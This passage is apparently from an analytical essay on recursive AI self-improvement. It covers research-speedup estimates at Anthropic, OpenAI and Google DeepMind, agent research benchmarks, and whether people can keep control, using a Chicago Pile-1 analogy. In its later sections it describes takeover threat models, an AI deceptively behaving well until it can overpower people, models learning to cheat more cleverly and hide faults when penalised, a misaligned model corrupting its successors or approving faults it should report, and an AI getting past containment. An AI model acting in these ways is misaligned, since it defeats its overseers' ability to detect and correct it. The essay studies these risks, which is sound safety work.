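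Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns to research effort in the model, and both have to be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the range of tasks AI can do (95% range 0.60 to 8.22). Both were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, the range of tasks alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the data are too weak to treat 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

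The higher estimate, for the range of tasks, depends on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, models would then take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work each time the horizon doubled. If people started with half the work, their share of the work would fall to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three.

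This is probably too optimistic. Deciding which experiment to run might take a person only an hour, but AI might still be bad at it long after it can complete month-long programming projects. If the remaining work is mostly such judgements, people's share will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests. However, the estimate has some room to fall, since it would still be about 1.35 if σ were set to zero, so that no task could make up for another.

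The efficiency estimate has almost no room to fall, and Tadepalli finds that it accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. It combines four figures for how much more efficient AI gets each year, ranging from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. These account for 2.6-fold of a roughly 6,900-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and the rest came from changes that help more in larger models. If a company with a fixed number of chips could find only the first kind, its efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and progress would slow sharply. That figure is surely too low, because the company could still look for ideas that work at its present scale, but it suggests that past efficiency gains depended heavily on growing computing power.

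Tadepalli's model leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and the possibility of AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make one more likely. The model also never reaches full automation, so it offers little evidence about what would happen after people stopped contributing.

Davidson and colleagues likewise find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. In their model, higher economic output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. A minimum generation time would keep growth finite, but it could still be rapid. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay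 hard to automate, or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

### Data and chips

Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate good work to AI systems that already outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got round this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The same method suits AI research, since agents can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It often doesn't suit biology, where the answer may depend on a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work with no clear way to score the results.

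A shortage of data may therefore affect what AI becomes good at more than whether the self-improvement loop continues. AI could become far better than people at designing AI systems while its knowledge of biology still depended on laboratory experiments. Such an AI would not be a superintelligence in the full sense, but it could still be very powerful.

Chips are the part of AI development most like fusion, because the factories and data centres take years to build, and bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. When OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of computing power, continued growth at the same rate would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch expected one around 2035 because larger clusters take longer to build.

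But AI, unlike a fusion reactor, can help with this work. Forethought distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip technology, or helps to produce more chips. It estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

The slowest loops have the best odds of continuing. One reason is probably that a second factory can make as many chips as the first without anyone having a new idea, so production suffers less as ideas get harder to find. The software loop could therefore stall within a year or two, and progress could accelerate again later as new factories opened. That would give people more time to respond, but only if they didn't mistake the pause for the end of the process.

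### What would slow the loop and what would stop it

Long training runs and slow chip production would delay progress but might not prevent it from accelerating for a while. The minimum time needed to build each generation of AI limits how often AI can improve, but each generation can still be much better than the last.

A shortage of experiments could stop software progress from accelerating. If researchers need experiments at nearly full scale and thinking can't replace them, millions of AI researchers will achieve little more than thousands would. Progress would then depend on how fast companies can add chips. Tasks that only people can do would have the same effect if AI never learned to do them, but would only delay the acceleration if AI kept learning more of them.

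Companies could find out which limit matters most by looking at what their AI researchers are waiting for. If computing power is the problem, good ideas will pile up untested, and adding agents without adding chips will hardly speed up progress. If time is the problem, agents will often have nothing useful to do until a training run finishes. If people are the problem, finished work will wait for someone to review it or decide what to do next, and people will still be doing the same few tasks after several generations of AI.

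Trammell proposes an experiment to find out when coordination becomes the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. They could then see the number of agents at which they began to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raised that number. The experiment wouldn't settle whether results from small models carry over to the largest ones.

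Much of the other evidence already exists inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report how much computing power, data, human tasks and slow processes limit their research. Ord would add generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. A single company's figures might still be misleading. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements shared between companies can make progress self-sustaining across the whole field even when no company could sustain it alone.

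## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

AI companies have begun to publish some information about how much AI is speeding up their research, and Anthropic has let outsiders examine its information. The results seem to conflict. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported that AI was not significantly speeding up its research. A Princeton-led team also gave AI agents whole research projects to do alone, and the agents failed.

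### The pace at three companies

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks ending on 29 October, METR interviewed about 15 people and saw Anthropic's computing budgets, staff surveys, test scores for unreleased models and records of how efficiently the company trained its models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's score on it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was about 1.7 until the latest internal models were added. After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer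 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. "Most" covers a wide range. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If it accounts for 55%, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.5 times. Both figures fit Anthropic's statement in its August risk report, as summarised by Benzinga (2026), that AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

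METR warns that the ratio of 1.9 may be too high because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it had been 25% faster, the ratio would be about 1.5. The index also leans towards tasks that software or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, note that METR isn't sure whether messier work has sped up too. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

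METR found no sign that a shortage of chips, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. METR's overall conclusions are probably sincere, since it takes no payment from AI companies and was free to publish them, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

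OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both put out figures that allow a rough comparison.

| Company | Measure | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its version of Epoch's index | (not public) | (not public) | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Internal index of 92 tests | 0.091 points a month | 0.118 points a month since April 2026 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | Its version of Epoch's index | 14 points a year (Epoch's estimate) | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | 1.2 |

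The OpenAI comparison is the weakest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a news article about OpenAI's November report, gives both rates, but the earlier rate is Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024. That estimate includes other companies' models, and its overlap with the recent period would hide part of any speed-up.

Google DeepMind published its figures in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 12 senior staff and found no significant acceleration of research as a whole. The rise in the company's index was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, but this doesn't show that nothing changed. A real rise of 30% would match the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Argon scored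 above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

Google's leaders have sounded more excited about self-improvement than its data justifies. In the week of the Argon report, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was behind the company's faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect. The effect may have changed between the two statements, since Google released more models in that time. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is much weaker evidence than the October index, because it came without a figure and his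 company is competing for customers.

### How productive researchers think they are

Anthropic's staff report large productivity gains from AI. In a survey of 130 employees that the company described in June, the typical respondent said they produced about four times as much with AI as without it (Business Standard, *Recursive self-improvement explained*). In the polls that METR used in the autumn, people working with the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain that staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). These were informal Slack polls, and a few very large answers can raise an average.

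Programmers have badly misjudged how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025 (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had actually added 19%.

The models in that trial are long out of date, and METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer ones. In February 2026, it reported that many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gained the most from AI, so their absence would make it look less useful. METR thought developers were likely getting more speed from AI by then than in 2025, but considered its data unreliable.

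It also matters what "four times as productive" means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the phrase literally, to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

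OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, as a separate choice, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each of the six is worth about 1.7 people. The answers are still guesses about a hypothetical, but the question makes people weigh the agents against something they would miss.

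Records of finished work don't depend on self-report, but they can also overstate the gain. Anthropic found that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026), by a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that the figure implies a large gain. In a simplified version of the argument, if code counts for a third of research output, multiplying the amount of code by some factor multiplies output by that factor's cube root. Eight times as much code would then double output, or multiply it by about 1.6 if half of the new code is padding. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

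Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would overstate the effect on progress, because research also needs chips. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research effort. In a simple model with that weighting, researchers who were 12 times as productive would make progress 2.3 times as fast, and researchers who were 1.7 times as productive would make it 1.2 times as fast. The first result is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the second is close to the change in OpenAI's index. Some of that agreement must be luck, given how rough the inputs are, but a twelvefold gain in researchers' productivity is compatible with only a twofold gain in the speed of progress.

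### What agents finish without help

OpenAI has published the most about what its agents can do on their own. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

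A second report followed on 18 November. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks agents could complete rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rates differ greatly by type of work.

| Type of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
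| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

These tasks come from people's jobs, so they are more informative than an artificial test. But the researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that part of the improvement could come from changes in those choices. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate would rise even with the same model. They might also have started delegating harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluded the unclear cases.

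Agents' working time has grown far faster than their results. By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May, but no measure in OpenAI's capability index grew that much. According to the September report, the tasks that agents can't do slow down the rest of the work. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but the company had many more chips to run them on.

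People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI asked its specialists where the main ideas behind two recent models came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all of the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Specialists in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with everything. Two models are too few to show a trend, and people may be reluctant to credit a machine, or too eager to do so when their company sells it. The question is still worth asking about future models, because choosing and inventing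 are the parts of research that agents have done least.

Google DeepMind reports that AI writes more than 75% of its production code. But agents completed only 11.9% of code changes from start to finish without human help in September, up from 7.5% in April.

### Whole projects without supervision

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on complete projects. They gave the agents the main research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, additional credit for chips, and full internet access, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' attempts.

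Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its main advantages are that the agent can't look up the answer and that the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is a poor substitute. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

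Both agents' papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and began well, choosing research directions close to the original authors'. Then they tested those directions on tiny or artificial datasets, got negative results and dropped them. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agents had other AI systems review the drafts dozens of times. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

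One of the graders, David Africa, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" (R&D World, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*). One paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, so the problem was not simply a lack of new ideas. The study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early beliefs and couldn't use feedback.

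The result calls for caution because two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead it, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are well known for doubting an intelligence explosion. The original authors also had months rather than six days. A reader suggested that the software around the model might have caused some of the failures, such as poor use of time, but almost all the same failures had already appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. The result therefore probably held for last summer's public models, but it is less certain for the unreleased models behind METR's findings.

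Epoch AI gave agents a narrower problem, rediscovering a training method, and the best agent achieved about 35% of the method's gain. Agents can do better when a computer can score each attempt. In an Anthropic experiment, people chose the problem, which was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week, while agents nearly solved it in 800 hours of combined work. That was roughly ten times the researchers' working time, but a company can run many agents at once.

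Even when a task has a clear score, agents may not be good value. METR had six models try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, which volunteers had already made more than 20 times as fast. It then worked out the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents are cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives horizons from $0 to $3,300. The best two models gained 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1%. That estimate is very uncertain, partly because the volunteers spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

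### Why these results can all be true

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save its user a lot of work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the whole task.

| Agent's success rate | 20 minutes to explain and check | 60 minutes to explain and check |
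|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.1 times as fast | 0.9 times as fast |
| 46% | 1.5 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 80% | 3.2 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast |

OpenAI's improvement from 23% to 46% could therefore turn agents from a slight nuisance into a real help, even if none of them can run a project. The right-hand column also shows one way programmers could have lost time using AI in 2025 while feeling it was doing their work for them.

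Supervision matters even more in long projects. The agents in the Princeton study needed someone to tell them on the first day that their dataset was too small, which might have taken a supervisor five minutes. People at AI companies do correct agents in this way, and in OpenAI's data they had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR also heard at Anthropic that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people. So a company could double its pace with agents that would fail completely if left alone for six days.

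Anthropic's index and the NanoGPT challenge both use tasks whose results a computer can check. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress on such tasks, but don't think it can lead to explosive progress without better judgement on open-ended questions. They may be right, but nobody has measured how much of the progress from one model to the next depends on that judgement, or how few people it takes to supply it.

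Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between companies. Anthropic may have better internal models, or may have been further behind its potential in 2024. METR studied only Anthropic, so its result is weak evidence about the whole industry. The companies also define a task, a success and a researcher differently. OpenAI, for example, counts everyone in its research organisation, including managers. Until the companies agree on a common measure, the difference between 1.9 and 1.3 could come from the companies themselves or from how they measure.

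### Whether the faster pace feeds itself

A company can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. Something like this may have happened before, when reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, arrived. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around that time. On three of its four measures, the best description was a one-off jump for these models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Companies had changed their training methods and were spending more computing power on each answer, which can explain a faster pace even if AI did none of the research.

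Three companies could each have doubled their pace over the past year and still have very different futures. Pace is measured relative to October 2025, which is set to 1.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a single boost | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each year's gain is half the last | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| The pace doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The 2026 column shows METR's measurement. Even the result in the bottom row would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because a company might get the same result by repeatedly doubling its staff and chips. METR made this point in a July note, explaining that finding AI's share of an acceleration requires subtracting what people and computing power contributed. METR added that faster progress becomes visible only after a company has built the better model, so the warning comes late.

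Whether AI progress accelerates without extra people or chips depends on how much faster a team works with the newest model than with the one before, and on how much more work the next improvement of the same size requires. If the speedup is larger than the increase in work, each generation takes less time to develop than the last. This is the *r* = 1 threshold again, but for a loop that still includes people.

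For example, suppose two companies each take six months to develop their first generation of AI, and each new model makes research 30% faster. If each generation takes 20% more work than the last at the first company, its next three generations take 5.5, 5.1 and 4.7 months. If each takes 40% more work at the second company, its next three take 6.5, 7.0 and 7.5 months. Staff at both companies would truthfully report that every new model had made them 30% faster, but only the first company would have a self-sustaining loop.

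A company could measure how much its newest model speeds up research by comparing teams randomly assigned that model with teams assigned the previous one, with equal staff and chips. The teams would have a month, say, to cut the computing power needed for a given result. Other teams, split the same way, would work on open-ended questions, and outside experts would grade their answers. To measure how much harder further progress has become, the company could have teams still using the older model start from the newest methods and time how much longer they take to make the next gain of the same size.

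One round would be weak evidence, since a single model can be unusually good or a single problem unusually easy. Three or four rounds would begin to distinguish between the rows of the table. That need not take years, as Anthropic finished training three successive unreleased models between July and October 2026.

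## Can the stages on the way to superintelligence be controlled?

Three new models in four months would help a company measure its self-improvement loop, but that pace leaves little time to find out what is wrong with one model before the next is ready. People have mostly controlled other technologies by building a version, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it before building another. Even terrible mistakes can be corrected this way. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mentions Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that exploded in 1954 with three times the expected force. Its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. Fallout reached inhabited islands, but physicists found the mistake and allowed for it in later bombs.

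Learning in this way depends on four conditions, and a self-improvement loop could undermine all of them:

1. People have time to notice a fault and respond before the next version arrives. In a fast loop, new versions may come sooner than companies and governments can act.
2. Each version is similar enough to the last for its lessons to carry over. If AI improves a great deal between releases, people miss the lessons of the stages in between.
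3. The builders understand what they have built. As AI takes over the research, people do less of it and understand less of it.
4. A fault stays in the product that has it. An AI system that helps to build its successor can pass its faults on.

### Why correcting mistakes could stop working

Speed causes trouble mainly when some things speed up more than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Only the dates would change if people also thought and talked ten times as fast. Because they don't, it is as if everyone were awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy later wrote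 that the president's advisers would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

Ord expects self-improvement to be uneven in this way, speeding up AI's abilities more than safety research, discussion inside companies or public understanding. The gap would also differ between fields. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

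Faster research alone could create large jumps between released models. If a company releases a model every three months and its research becomes ten times as fast, each release will contain two and a half years of progress at the old rate, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Progress might be smooth inside the company, but everyone outside would see GPT-4 followed directly by GPT-5. Ord says this would remove any opportunity for society to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. That seems too strong, since a company could stop to study or release the versions in between, though it would have to choose to do so while its competitors hurried on.

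The loss of understanding has probably already begun. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Each time researchers correct an agent, they learn something about what agents get wrong. With fewer corrections, they lose the chance to find faults and the expertise to fix them.

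Inherited faults are harder to judge. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing this. Ord warns that one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system after it. Corruption could also happen by accident, if an AI that writes training data or grades answers passes its own mistakes on to the next model. In a well-known software precedent from 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that copied a hidden flaw into every new compiler people built with it, even after they had removed all trace of the flaw from the source code. Chan and colleagues give the Hugging Face break-in as an example of AI getting past containment, but they have no comparable example of an AI system corrupting its successor.

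### The attempt that cannot be repeated

Yudkowsky thinks that learning from mistakes must fail with the first AI strong enough to overpower people, even if it works everywhere else. People can test and correct weaker AIs, but this one has to be safe already, because if it isn't, nobody will be able to build another. Tests on weaker systems help only if the results carry over to stronger ones, and a misaligned AI would have reason to behave well until it could overpower people.

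*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* contrasts this with Fermi's 1942 reactor, which stood under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of Chicago without a containment building. An unexpected effect could have left part of the city uninhabitable. The essay does not condemn the gamble, partly because the United States was at war and partly because the experiment could not have destroyed humanity.

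This argument doesn't depend on self-improvement or on fast progress. However slowly AI develops, some system will be the first that people could not overpower. The speed of progress affects how much that system differs from the last one people were able to test. The tests should be a fairly good guide if the two systems are nearly the same, but may be of little use if the equivalent of two and a half years of progress separates them. The argument is also weaker if no single system is decisive, for example because many systems of similar strength belong to rival companies and can check one another.

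### What kept the first reactor slow

In a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) used Fermi's reactor to argue that an AI might become vastly more intelligent soon after it crossed some threshold. He noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the reactor ran. But Fermi stayed in control after the reactor crossed its threshold, because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late, which kept the reaction slow.

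When a uranium nucleus splits, prompt neutrons appear within about a hundred-trillionth of a second. Delayed neutrons, about 0.65% of the total, take about 13 seconds on average, and a few take minutes.

At Fermi's *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,155 rounds, because 1.0006 multiplied by itself that many times is about 2. With prompt neutrons alone, each round would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed by an average of 13 seconds, which adds about 0.085 seconds to the average round. So 1,155 rounds take about 100 seconds, close to the two minutes that Fermi's team observed.

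| | With the late neutrons | With prompt neutrons alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average round | 0.085 seconds | under 0.0001 seconds |
| Time to double | about 2 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Time to double 14 times (about 16,000-fold) | 28 minutes | 1.4 seconds |

Fermi controlled the reaction with a wooden plank covered in cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. He had it pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. If the climb had taken 1.4 seconds instead of 28 minutes, nobody could have pushed the plank back in time. Power station operators still rely on the late neutrons. They can hold a reactor steady for months by making small adjustments to keep *k* very close to 1, as long as they never let it rise to 0.65% above 1, where prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction.

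So people can hold a self-amplifying process at an intermediate level if it grows little in the time they need to notice a change and act. If they need a time *D* to respond and the process doubles every *T*, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) before they can correct it. The table applies this to AI. The 109-day column uses METR's doubling time, on its original tasks, for the time horizon of models released since 2024.

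| Time to notice and correct | Doubles every 109 days | Doubles every month | Doubles every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 8 times | 8,000 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 17 million times | (off the scale) |

At the present pace, a company that can withdraw a model within two weeks of noticing a problem acts before AI has changed much, but AI will have changed considerably by the time a parliament passes a law two years later. If the doubling time fell to a week, even the company would be too slow.

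People slow AI research much as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor. Even if people do only 1% of the work, their share can take up most of the time and set the pace. If AI takes over that last 1%, research speeds up sharply, and the loop loses the step at which people were most likely to notice a problem. AI companies are trying to remove this human delay, whereas the delay in a reactor is permanent.

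Fermi also had a theory that told him where the danger began. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* credits this understanding, rather than any safety equipment or inspections, with saving Chicago, and adds that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. That is a serious weakness in the comparison for anyone hoping to copy Fermi. A slow process gives people time to respond, but they still need to know which changes are dangerous. (On the other hand, nobody has demonstrated that AI has a threshold as sharp as a reactor's.)

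### Warnings and practice

Gradual progress could give researchers some of the understanding they lack. In his 2018 essay on takeoff, Christiano expected that a slow takeoff, as he defined it, would make it obvious that AI was about to transform the world, let researchers try different approaches to safety, and give governments time to respond. The Hugging Face break-in was a warning of this kind, and it came while people could still recover from it. Chan and colleagues add that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics or computer security, long before it becomes superhuman in general.

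But Christiano wrote in the same essay that, even with gradual progress, all this would happen within only a few years and people could easily fail to prepare. He is now much more alarmed. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a high risk within three years of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stresses that this is a personal judgement with no quantitative model behind it.

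In his commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world ten years ago, apart from the timing. Without relying on a sudden jump, Christiano says in the interview that people would quite likely become unable to control AI at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion, and that companies' risk assessments are probably not good enough to detect things going wrong.

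Control depends partly on how many chances people have to correct mistakes, and faster progress leaves fewer chances even if it is just as smooth. If finding, understanding and fixing a fault takes six months, people can make twenty corrections during ten years of progress, but only two if AI makes the same progress in one year.

Some warnings may also disappear without anyone fixing the problem. Christiano's lectures describe how training rewards models for high scores, so they learn to cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The cracks in ITER's cooling pipes, by contrast, could not adapt to avoid detection. If a correction teaches an AI system to hide a fault, its developers will see fewer incidents and may conclude that they have fixed it.

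Gradual progress helps only if people use the time well, and it may make one problem harder. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, many organisations will own powerful systems before anyone can reliably make them safe, and any safe system will have to compete with the others.

### Letting AI do the safety work

AI could also speed up safety research, which would give people more corrections per year. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons that an intelligence explosion might be less dangerous than they fear. Anthropic's agents outperformed two human researchers on the problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, which is some evidence that this can work. But Mowshowitz writes in the newsletter *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

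Controlling the stages on the way to superintelligence depends on how much safety work gets done for each step in AI's abilities. If capability research and safety research both become ten times as fast, each step gets as much safety work as before, but in a tenth of the time. The balance changes if AI can do 90% of capability research but only half of safety research, and does its share a hundred times as fast as people would. By Amdahl's law, capability research then goes about nine times as fast and safety research about twice as fast, so each step gets less than a quarter of the safety work it gets today.

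Safety research will probably be harder to automate. A computer can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but no simple score shows whether a model would act against its users in a situation nobody has tested. People have to judge much of the evidence, and they can't work much faster than they do now. A company could compensate by assigning far more of its chips and agents to safety, which would help most with problems that have a clear test.

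People would also have to trust the AI that did the work. A misaligned model that helped check its successor could approve the faults it should report. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. One partial answer is to have older models, which people understand better, check the work of newer ones, but the gap between them grows as progress speeds up.

### More than success or disaster

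MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, held by some people who expect superintelligence. On this view, everything depends on alignment, because people lose control for good if they fail to align superintelligence, and it solves their other problems if they succeed.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion," a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Total human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that AI's research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because each year AI needs a tenth as much computing power to run and companies have 2.5 times as much of it available. People would then have to make a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, about new weapons, the legal status of AI systems that might deserve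 moral concern, and who owns resources in space. A small group could also use an obedient superintelligence to seize power, so alignment alone would not prevent a disaster.

An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these problems, but some will arrive before it does. Others have solutions that are available only beforehand, such as an agreement to share power. Rival countries or companies may sign one while each still thinks it might lose, but the winner will have little reason to sign afterwards.

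Yudkowsky could accept all of this and still say that people who lose control to a misaligned AI won't get to make any of these decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse include AI takeover among their challenges, so they don't really dispute that point. Their argument does weaken the idea that improving the intermediate stages is useless unless someone can guarantee the final one. Better security or faster government decisions would be valuable in most futures where people keep control, and might make those futures more likely.

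### Whether an AI would build its successor

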